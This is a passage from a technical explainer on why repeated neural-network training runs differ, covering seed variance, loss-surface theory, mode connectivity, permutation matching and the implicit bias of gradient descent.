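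Jordan attributes the remaining spread in test error to calibration. For example, among the images that 30 to 40% of the trained networks label as cats, about 30 to 40% are cats. Jordan proved that if a task has two classes, this property holds exactly, and all runs have the same true error, then the expected variance of test error is the mean error divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test images. With a mean error of 5% and 10,000 images, that is $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as in the example above. He checked the formula on the 511 ways of dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups, and its predictions closely matched the measured spreads.

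Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 papers on language processing and judged that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as fixing a single seed for replicability. He recommended tuning the seed like any other setting. For a recipe like Jordan's 64-epoch one, tuning the seed would improve the published score but gain almost nothing on new images. Picard suspected that the field tunes seeds unintentionally, because researchers who keep adjusting a model also try many seeds, and reviewers favour the papers with the best results.

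Seeds are only one source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks involving images, text and the binding of peptides to immune proteins. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. The largest source was the sample of data, which they varied by redrawing the training and test sets. Starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the data, or repeating the automatic search for settings such as the learning rate, caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights.

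Some of the variance from redrawing the data is again noise from a finite test set. Even so, an experiment that varies only the seed does not show how much results would differ if another team collected its own data and tuned its own settings. Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two methods, with each method run once. These comparisons indicated an improvement in about 10% of the cases where there was none, and missed about 75% of the improvements that were large enough to matter.

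The effects of different sources of randomness do not simply add up, so removing one source may not reduce the spread by much. Jordan reproduced an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can cause as much variation as changing the whole seed, though this depended on the length of training.

### Loss and task scores in language models

A language model's loss on held-out text varies very little between training runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in held-out loss across five runs of a 50-million-weight model. On a loss of about 3, that would be less than 0.1%. The random seed contributed more to this variation than the limited size of the held-out set did, so the runs did differ slightly in quality.

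The largest models with repeated runs show the same stability. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model and a model with about 32 billion weights on a trillion tokens each, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. They ran one recipe three times on each model. Held-out loss differed between runs by at most 0.064% for the smaller model and 0.04% for the larger.

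Task scores varied much more. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the best and worst of the three runs was 2.2% of the score for the smaller model and 0.9% for the larger. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the gaps were 9.8% and 6.3%. The smaller model scores about 30 out of 100 on MMLU-Pro, so its gap was about 3 points. Agrusa and colleagues warn that three runs may understate the true variability.

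In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-weight models on 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The table gives the results for five of their tests. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, and the others are multiple-choice tests of common sense or science. The standard deviations are averages over 21 points during training.

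| Test | Questions | Mean final score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.41 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 points |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points |

HellaSwag has about a hundred times as many questions as COPA and about a tenth of its standard deviation. The variance formula gives the same ratio if the questions in the two tests are equally uncertain. In all five tests the standard deviation is below the limit for independent mistakes, so this much variation could arise even if the runs were equally able, though that doesn't prove they are. Jordan's split-half check would help here too, because a model that is really better at a task should do better on both halves of the questions.

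Task scores are also noisier because each answer is either right or wrong. A tiny change in probabilities can change the answer to a question where two options are nearly tied. When Madaan and colleagues instead scored the models by the probabilities the models gave to answers, the results varied much less. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation at the end of training fell from 2.2% of the mean to 0.26%.

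*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with more seeds but smaller models. It compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Scores at each size were generally consistent, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million weights, where the training loss spiked and task scores dropped sharply. Runs with similar scores still gave many different answers. Agreement between the answers of different seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is full agreement.

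At intermediate model sizes, how much runs differ depends heavily on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. HellaSwag scores and held-out loss were relatively stable across runs, but accuracy on other tests varied greatly, even with the data order fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a baseline had average task scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of the noise in each task's score.

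A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how much test error varies. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations from three seeds that range from 0.03 to 0.56 points across comparable settings. With three runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from about half the estimate to about six times it. A standard deviation of 0.03 points from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a training recipe is unusually stable.

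Studies also differ in what they change between seeds. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both text and images, the seeds changed the starting weights but not the order of the data. The paper treats its reported spread as a lower bound.

### Where runs diverge in score

Runs differ more when training stops early. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation in test error among Jordan's networks was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if mistakes on different images were independent. He estimated the standard deviation in true error at 0.52 points, about 16 times the figure after 64 epochs. After 4 epochs, some networks really are better than others, and a network that does well on one half of the test images tends to do well on the other half.

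Fine-tuning, which takes a model that has already had general training and trains it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, can produce still larger differences. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task with a few thousand sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.80 points in test error and an estimated 0.21 in true error. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Trying several seeds and keeping the best one is therefore worthwhile for the larger model, though it hardly helps with the smaller one. Both models used the same data, so a small data set alone does not make runs diverge.

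Newer language models can have the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. Independent mistakes cannot make scores vary more than the sampling error, so if the two figures are on the same scale, some of these runs were really better than others. Such experiments may miss an important source of variation, because they usually start from a single pretrained model.

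Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a small language model on synthetic data with 278 different seeds, then fine-tuned each resulting model on a new task. The pretraining seed generally affected the result much more than the fine-tuning seed. Final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning, out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on combinations absent from the fine-tuning data, ranged from 7% to 50%.

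Reinforcement learning may produce a wider spread between runs, because the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A small early difference changes which attempts it makes and therefore what it learns next. Large swings in scores are not enough to show this, since the same trained model can score differently each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each without retraining them. Their scores on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, purely because the models sample their answers at random. These tests have so few questions that one can be worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

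*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the second kind. Researchers measuring the effect of retraining need to reduce it enough to detect differences between the trained models.

Small networks can also be unstable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) examined whether language models learn faster if they first train on artificial sequences. With 154-million-weight models and three runs per setup, some setups produced a gain in one run and a loss in another. Each gain or loss is a difference between two models, so modest variation in each model's result can reverse its sign. But size alone does not reliably predict stability, since the two failed runs in the study by van der Wal and colleagues were at the largest of their five sizes.

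Runs that would eventually reach the same score can also differ when training stops if they learn a task abruptly at different times. For example, if half the runs have jumped from 25% to 45% by then and the rest are still at 25%, the standard deviation is 10 points. Madaan and colleagues saw a sudden jump on MMLU in a 13-billion-weight model after about 800 billion tokens, but they had only one run at that size, so they could not tell whether the timing depends on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues found that broad phases of training came at similar steps across seeds for their four smaller model sizes, which suggests that timing does not always vary much.

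### Recipes chosen for stability

Nearly all of these measurements come from recipes already tuned to work well, and tuning tends to remove unstable settings. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of a range of learning rates. A rate of 0.5 gave both the lowest mean error and the smallest spread. Doubling it to 1.0 raised the standard deviation of test error only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but he estimated that the variance of true error rose fivefold.

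Explicit regularisation also helps make test error consistent between runs. Jordan's standard recipe used weight decay and random alterations to the training images. Without these alterations, the mean error rose to about 12.5%. To control for the higher error, he compared these networks with others that had the same mean error because they trained on only a fifth of the images. The networks trained without image alterations had 3.5 times as much variance in test error.

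Researchers have strong reasons to settle on a stable recipe before paying for repeated runs of a large model. The recipe that Agrusa and colleagues ran three times keeps the last 15% of the network's layers at higher precision. When they used a closely related recipe with 4-bit arithmetic in every layer of the 8-billion-weight model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The loss differences of less than 0.1% come from a recipe that avoids this known failure, so they cannot be used to estimate how often gradient descent would succeed with untuned settings.

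## The loss surface where training ends

Two runs of the same well-tuned training recipe end at different weights but with nearly equal test errors. One possible reason is that a large network has many minima, almost all about equally good. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) gave a mathematical argument for this in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, based on the physics of disordered magnets.

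### A network as a spin glass

A spin glass is a model of a magnet whose parts, called spins, interact with random strengths. Its energy is a random function of all the spins, and mathematicians know much about where the low points of such functions lie. Choromanska and colleagues wanted to apply these results to neural networks, treating the weights as the spins and the training loss as the energy.

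They started from a fully connected network with one output, whose hidden units apply the function $\max(0, x)$, known as ReLU. A ReLU unit passes on a positive signal unchanged and blocks a negative one, so the output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

$$Y = q \sum_{\text{paths } p} x_p \, a_p \, w_p^{(1)} w_p^{(2)} \cdots w_p^{(H)}$$

Here $x_p$ is the input value where the path starts, $a_p$ is 1 if every unit on the path lets the signal through and 0 otherwise, and the $w$ terms are the $H$ weights along the path. The constant $q$ only sets the scale. This formula is exact, but treating it as a spin glass requires several assumptions.

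| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| The inputs on different paths are independent draws from a normal distribution | Each pixel starts many paths, and nearby pixels tend to be alike |
| Every path is open with the same probability, whatever the input | The input and the weights together determine which paths are open |
| A small set of distinct weights, spread evenly over the connections, can replace the full set | Many weights are redundant, but nothing spreads them evenly |
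| The average squared weight is fixed | Training changes the size of the weights |

With these assumptions, and with constants left out, the training loss becomes

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}} \sum_{i_1, \dots, i_H = 1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1 \dots i_H} \, w_{i_1} \cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda} w_i^2 = 1,$$

where every $X$ is an independent normal random number and $\Lambda$ is the number of distinct weights. This is the energy of a standard spin glass. The simplification is drastic. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden units and one output has 2,525 weights and 2,500 paths. The spin-glass version has 50 weights and 2,500 independent random numbers, although a real image would supply only 100 numbers.

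Known theorems then describe the critical points, where the slope is zero. When $\Lambda$ is large, almost every local minimum lies in a narrow band just above the global minimum. Critical points above the band are almost all saddle points, from which the loss still falls in many directions. The top of the band is at $-2\Lambda\sqrt{(H-1)/H}$. For a network with two hidden layers ($H=3$), this is $-1.633\Lambda$, and the global minimum is about $-1.657\Lambda$. The average loss over random weights is zero, so even a minimum at the top of the band achieves 98.5% of the greatest possible reduction from that average. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends in this band and that the minima there all have low test error.

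### What the theory misses and what the experiments show

The theorems concern only training loss. The final formula no longer contains the labels, so the model has the same kind of loss surface whether the labels are true or random. The model therefore cannot explain why test error is low with true labels and close to chance with random ones.

The spin glass model also wrongly predicts that the time needed to find the global minimum grows exponentially with the size of an overparameterised network. In practice, these networks routinely fit every training example and bring the loss close to zero, its lowest possible value.

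Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call the assumptions "very strong". They removed one restriction by extending the derivation beyond ReLU units. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently stopped trying to derive a spin glass from a network, and instead use spin glasses as a simple setting for studying gradient descent in many dimensions.

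The experiments used real networks, so they do not depend on the assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each from different random weights, on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The networks had one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units. The test losses of the larger networks were closer together, even after rescaling to allow for their lower average. Small networks got stuck at poor minima more often. Only around 1% of the eigenvalues of the smaller networks' Hessians were negative, so SGD had not stopped at a high saddle point.

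This is good evidence that larger networks give more consistent results. But it does not test the theory, because a network with one hidden layer has $H=2$, which makes the loss in the spin-glass model quadratic. A quadratic function on a sphere has only one minimum, apart from a copy with all the signs reversed. The model has many nearly equal minima only when the network has at least two hidden layers.

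The experiments also sampled only the minima that SGD reached, so they support the claim that most training runs of a large network perform similarly, but not the stronger claim that most of its local minima do. Networks trained with an attack set fit the training data and still have high test error, so some minima are much worse than the ones SGD finds.

Choromanska and colleagues add that searching for the lowest possible training loss is pointless in a large network and may cause overfitting. As evidence, they report that the correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. But the correlation was still positive, so runs with lower training loss tended to have lower test loss. The results therefore support the claim that the search is pointless better than the claim that it may cause overfitting.

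### Paths of low loss between separate runs

In 2018, two groups independently found paths connecting the minima reached by separate training runs, with almost no rise in loss along them. This differs from a spin glass, where the barrier between a local minimum and the global one grows in proportion to $\Lambda$. If real networks behaved the same way, high barriers would separate the minima reached by different runs of a large network.

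Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts, with final weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. They first moved in a straight line from one to the other, and the loss rose steeply on the way. They then tried a curve with one adjustable control point $\theta$:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

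To find a good $\theta$, they repeatedly picked a random $t$, computed the training loss of the network with weights $\phi(t)$, and took a gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The endpoints stayed fixed. The table gives the highest test error on each path.

| Network and data | Worse endpoint | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
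| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

VGG-16 is another convolutional network, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The network halfway along the straight line between two good VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100 does no better than guessing, but a gentle curve between the two avoids this drop in accuracy. The method also worked for a small language model. Its perplexity on test text, which measures uncertainty about the next word, was about 79 at the endpoints and at most 84 on the curve, compared with 616 on the straight line.

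Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry to connect two solutions with a chain of networks. They moved each network downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. For one DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, the training loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.0008 at the solutions and 0.0046 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 5.6% to 6.0% for the DenseNet, and from 21.4% to 23.6% for their smallest network, which had a single convolutional layer.

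Barriers generally shrank as Draxler and colleagues made the networks wider and deeper, the opposite of what happens in a spin glass. Both groups' figures are upper limits on the barrier heights, because a better search might find a lower path.

Some paths of this kind are trivial. Garipov and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network without batch normalisation, multiplying the weights of every layer by a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and the biases of layer $i$ by $t^i$, shrinks all the final scores by the same factor, so the predictions don't change. A path can therefore shrink one network to zero and grow another from there, and the training error never exceeds that of the worse network except at zero itself. The training loss does rise a lot on this path, so a finding about loss is more informative than one about training error.

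The networks along the curves in the table, however, make different predictions. For ResNet-164, combining the predictions of an endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve gave as low an error as combining two separately trained networks. More than one such curve can connect the same endpoints. For VGG-16, two searches between endpoints 50 units apart found curves whose bends were 29.6 units apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks.

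Spare capacity may explain why larger networks have lower barriers. Draxler and colleagues give the example of two hidden units that have to swap roles. In a network with no other units, the swap passes through settings that misclassify some examples. A third unit with an output weight of zero allows the swap to happen without changing the network's function at any point. The third unit first copies the second unit's input weights, which doesn't affect the output, and then gradually takes over its output weight. The second unit can then replace the first in the same way, and the first can replace the third.

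### Matching hidden units

Swaps matter because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units of a layer, then, as *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) sets out,

$$\sigma(Wz + b) = P^{\top} \sigma(PWz + Pb),$$

so the next layer can undo the reordering. A single layer of 500 units has $500!$ orderings, or about $10^{1134}$. Two runs have no reason to end with the same one.

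Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can have a loss barrier on the straight line between them. With ReLU units, the network $\sigma(w_1x) + \sigma(w_2x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$ when its weights are $(1,-1)$, and also when they are $(-1,1)$. Halfway between the two, the weights are $(0,0)$ and the output is always zero. Swapping the units of one network before averaging removes the barrier.

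The usual measure of the loss barrier between two networks $A$ and $B$ with similar loss, as given in *BUMP* (2026), is

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)A + \lambda B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(A) + L(B)\big).$$

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that SGD solutions would usually have no loss barrier on the straight line between them once their units were in matching order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three methods for finding such an order and used them to connect pairs of large ResNets without a barrier, in seconds to minutes. They could not do this reliably for thin networks, and suspected that reordering is only one of the relationships between separately trained networks.

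Even a simple linear network can have zero-loss solutions that are disconnected from each other. Suppose a network outputs $w_1w_2x$ and has to output 1 when $x=1$. The solutions satisfy $w_1w_2=1$ and form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Reordering hidden units can't connect them because this network has only one. For linear networks with invertible weight matrices and at least two units in each hidden layer, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that some reordering always puts two zero-loss solutions on the same connected piece, so a path joins them, though it may not be straight.

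Matching two networks is also easier than matching many. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier evidence supports only pairwise matching, where each pair may need its own reordering. The stronger claim is that each network has one ordering that connects it to all the others at once. The paper offers first evidence that this may be possible, since barriers among three networks shrank as width increased. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a related weakness in how the *Git Re-Basin* method handles more than two networks. The method matches each network to the average of the others, but that average may itself have high loss. Merging the networks in pairs avoids this but takes more computation.

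For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the connection after matching improves with width and gets worse with depth, according to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), which extends matching to networks that send each input to only some of their parts. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening can be enough without any reordering, with merged networks performing as well as the originals. A small barrier between very wide networks therefore does not prove that matching removed it.

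Reordering units is not enough to remove the barrier between training runs of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 with four seeds. Without matching, the barrier was 1.69, large given that guessing among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3. Matching units by their outputs removed only part of the barrier. A learned method that used a wider set of symmetries reduced it to zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

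Transformers have these extra symmetries because they compare tokens using two matrices, $Q$ and $K$, that affect the result only through their product $QK^{\top}$. Replacing $Q$ with $QR$ and $K$ with $K(R^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix $R$, and there are far more such matrices than reorderings.

Where matching works, two runs differ less than their weights suggest, though the matched networks can still compute different functions and make different mistakes. Matching also doesn't show when during training the runs separate. Jordan's result for one-bit changes to the starting weights concerns test error, so it doesn't establish whether such a small change also creates a barrier.

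### Bad solutions close to the usual route

The results so far cover only solutions that ordinary training finds. If all bad solutions were far from the path SGD takes, it would be easy to explain why ordinary runs don't reach them. Huang and colleagues looked for bad solutions near that path, using a small classification problem called the Swiss roll, in which two classes of points wind around each other in a spiral.

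They ran SGD from a random start and saved the weights every ten epochs. From each saved point, they then trained with the poisoned loss, which rewards wrong answers on extra examples. They wrote that "bad minima are everywhere". Every search ended at a solution that fitted the training set almost perfectly but classified less than 53% of test points correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The original SGD run reached 98.5% on the test set.

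The evidence shows that bad solutions lie close by, but it comes from one two-dimensional problem, and the poisoned searches followed a different loss from the one that SGD follows. It doesn't show that ordinary training is at risk of reaching those solutions. Fan and colleagues found on parts of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that adding wrong labels equal to only about 3% of the training set led to solutions with noticeably smaller volume. Training may therefore still be unlikely to reach nearby bad solutions, because they occupy little volume.

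In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used no poisoned data. They arranged two classes of points in rings so that a circle between the inner rings separated the classes. Training found this circle when the gap between the inner rings was wide. When they narrowed the gap, a circle still separated the classes, but ordinary SGD found irregular boundaries that picked out individual points of one class, and two seeds gave two different boundaries. Whether ordinary training finds the simple solution therefore depends on the data, even when the rule is easy.

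Liu and colleagues reached bad solutions by changing the starting weights instead of the loss. In the random-label stage described earlier, they trained on several copies of each training image, each with some pixels blanked out and its own random label. The table adds results for their other training recipes to those for plain SGD and momentum, again as test errors of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training error was zero or almost zero in every case.

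| Training on the true labels | Random start | Start from weights fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 15.2% | 44.0% |
| With weight decay | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| With random image alterations | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| With momentum | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| With image alterations and weight decay | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| With all three | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The same pattern appeared in four architectures and four data sets. The bad start lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to 40 points, though by much less for DenseNet. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, because it changes the loss surface far from any solution and so makes good solutions easier to find. The table supports this for bad starts. From a random start, plain SGD avoids the bad solutions on its own, and even from a bad start, adding momentum alone is nearly enough to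 avoid them.

Liu and colleagues' measurements of distance are weaker evidence. From the bad start, ResNet-18 appeared to travel about 60 times as far with all three additions as with plain SGD, which they interpret as an escape from the bad region. But they divided each distance by the size of the final weights, which weight decay reduces. Shrinking every weight to a thirteenth of its starting size, with no other change, would give a distance of 12 on this measure, close to the measured value of 12.4.

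They also used only standard learning rates, and note that an unusually large rate for a few steps could force plain SGD out of a bad start. The 44.0% figure therefore applies to one common training setup, and other forms of gradient descent might escape the bad start.

### Why a low-loss path does not imply equal test error

Connected solutions need not generalise equally well. In the earlier two-weight model, the interpolating solutions form the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. A straight path with zero loss joins any two of them, but the prediction for the new input $(1,0)$ is $w_1$, which can be any number.

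Spare units make the same thing possible in a neural network. Take a good network $A$ and a poisoned network $B$, each with one hidden layer of $m$ units, that both fit the training data. Put $A$ into a network with $2m$ hidden units and set the output weights of the other $m$ to zero. Then give these idle units the input weights of $B$, which changes nothing in the output. Finally, reduce the output weights of $A$ while raising those of $B$, so that the network computes

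$$(1-\lambda) f_A(x) + \lambda f_B(x)$$

as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the training loss of this mixture is never higher than the same weighted average of the two separate losses. The path therefore has no barrier, yet it leads from the test error of $A$ to the test error of $B$.

A wide network can therefore have good and bad solutions in one connected region, with no barrier to keep training near the good ones. Low barriers rule out isolated valleys. The argument of Wu, Zhu and E seems to require counting minima or giving each one its own basin, and low barriers make that harder. The total basin volumes of good and bad solutions are still well defined, because they depend only on where training ends.

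Garipov and colleagues also found flat test error along their curves, which does not follow from the low training loss. Their search minimised only the training loss, so it could have found a curve through solutions with high test error. For VGG-16, the control point even started at the midpoint of the straight line between the curve's endpoints, close to where test error reached 90%. But the search was itself a form of gradient descent, so we cannot tell how much of its success is due to the loss surface and how much to the algorithm.

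## Which solution gradient descent picks in linear models

In linear models, we can separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the loss surface. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. With squared loss, all its interpolating solutions are equally flat, as in the earlier two-weight model, yet gradient descent still ends at a particular one, which a short proof identifies.

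### Why the weights end up as small as possible

For $n$ training examples, the squared loss and its slope are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

The gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so every step adds such a combination to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a linear combination of the training inputs, and their limit $w^*$ is one too. If the step size is small enough, $w^*$ fits the data exactly.

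Now take any other weights $v$ that fit the data. Both $v$ and $w^*$ give the output $y_i$ on every training input, so $(v - w^*) \cdot x_i = 0$ for every $i$. The difference $v - w^*$ is therefore perpendicular to all the training inputs, and hence to $w^*$, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|v\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 + \|v - w^*\|^2 > \|w^*\|^2.$$

So $w^*$ has the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the interpolating solutions.

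Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that the argument also covers SGD, because the gradient on a random batch is still a combination of training inputs. It covers momentum too, if the weights start at zero. As long as training converges, the step size and batch noise don't change which solution it reaches, only the path the weights take to get there.

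The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights, because training never changes their component perpendicular to every training input. As Josz (2026) sets out in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, the limit is the minimum-norm solution plus this component. With 1,000 weights, 100 training examples and independent normal starting weights, the component has on average 90% of the starting weights' squared length. Two seeds therefore lead to different interpolating solutions, which are close together only if the starting weights are small.

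### One training example, four answers

Suppose the only training example is the input $(1,2)$ with target 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it. The gradient is always a multiple of $(1,2)$, so gradient descent from zero moves in that direction and stops at $(1,2)$. If it starts from $(1,0)$, where the output is 1, it adds $0.8 \times (1,2)$ to bring the output to 5 and ends at $(1.8, 1.6)$.

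Other algorithms use the same slopes differently. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope. Here that is always $w_2$, so starting from zero, it ends at $(0, 2.5)$. Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. Starting from zero, with steps that shrink over time, it ends at $(5/3, 5/3)$.

| Algorithm and start | Final weights | Sum of absolute weights | Euclidean norm | Largest absolute weight | Output for $(1,0)$ |
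|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ | $(1, 2)$ | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Coordinate descent from $(0,0)$ | $(0, 2.5)$ | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| Sign descent from $(0,0)$ | $(5/3, 5/3)$ | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent from $(1,0)$ | $(1.8, 1.6)$ | 3.40 | 2.41 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

All four solutions have zero training loss but give different predictions for the new input $(1,0)$. The model, data and loss are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the algorithm and its starting point. Writing the same linear function as a product of several weights can also change the solution.

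Coordinate descent is associated with the sum of absolute weights, gradient descent with the Euclidean norm, and sign descent with the largest absolute weight. With squared loss and a start from zero, only gradient descent reaches the solution that is smallest in its own measure in general. Gunasekar and colleagues tested an algorithm matched to another norm on two training examples, $(1,1,1)$ with target 1 and $(1,2,0)$ with target 10. The solution it reached depended on the step size, and even with tiny steps it was not the smallest in that norm.

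On the same data, sign descent does not find the solution whose largest weight is smallest in absolute value. With tiny steps from zero, it ends at about $(0.33, 4.83, -4.17)$, whose largest weight is 4.83, although $(1, 4.5, -4.5)$ also fits both examples with a largest weight of 4.5. The gradient always points along the same line when there is a single training example, but with two, the errors shrink at different rates and the gradient changes direction. Gradient descent still adds only linear combinations of the training inputs, but taking the signs of such a combination usually gives a vector that is not a linear combination of those inputs.

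The proof carries over to mirror descent, a family of algorithms that take the gradient step on a transformed version of the weights. One version multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta g_j}$, where $g_j$ is the slope for that weight, so it adds combinations of the inputs to the logarithms of the weights. On the one-example problem, starting from $(1,1)$, it ends at about $(1.35, 1.82)$, whereas gradient descent ends at $(1.4, 1.8)$. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent ends at the solution closest to its start, where the transformation determines how distance is measured.

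### Classification and the maximum margin

The usual loss for classification with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, is the logistic loss. On each example it equals $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u = y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive if the prediction is correct. If the data are linearly separable, some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every $u$ and lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow without bound during gradient descent. Separable data are common in overparameterised models. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that with far more dimensions than examples, the minimum-norm fit to the labels separates the data with high probability.

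Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no predictions, so only their direction matters. The margin of a direction is

$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)}{\|w\|},$$

the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example, if all are classified correctly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin, whatever the starting weights. With a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

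$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\| \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The maximum-margin direction is thus also a minimum-norm solution, except that each example now has to reach an output of at least 1 on the correct side instead of an exact target.

The proof relies on the exponential tail of the loss. When predictions are confident, the loss on an example is close to $e^{-u}$, and each step is proportional to

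$$\sum_i e^{-u_i}\, y_i x_i.$$

An example with $u = 20$ then counts about 1/22,000 as much as one with $u = 10$. These differences grow with the weights, until only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction. The direction therefore becomes a combination of those examples with positive coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum margin.

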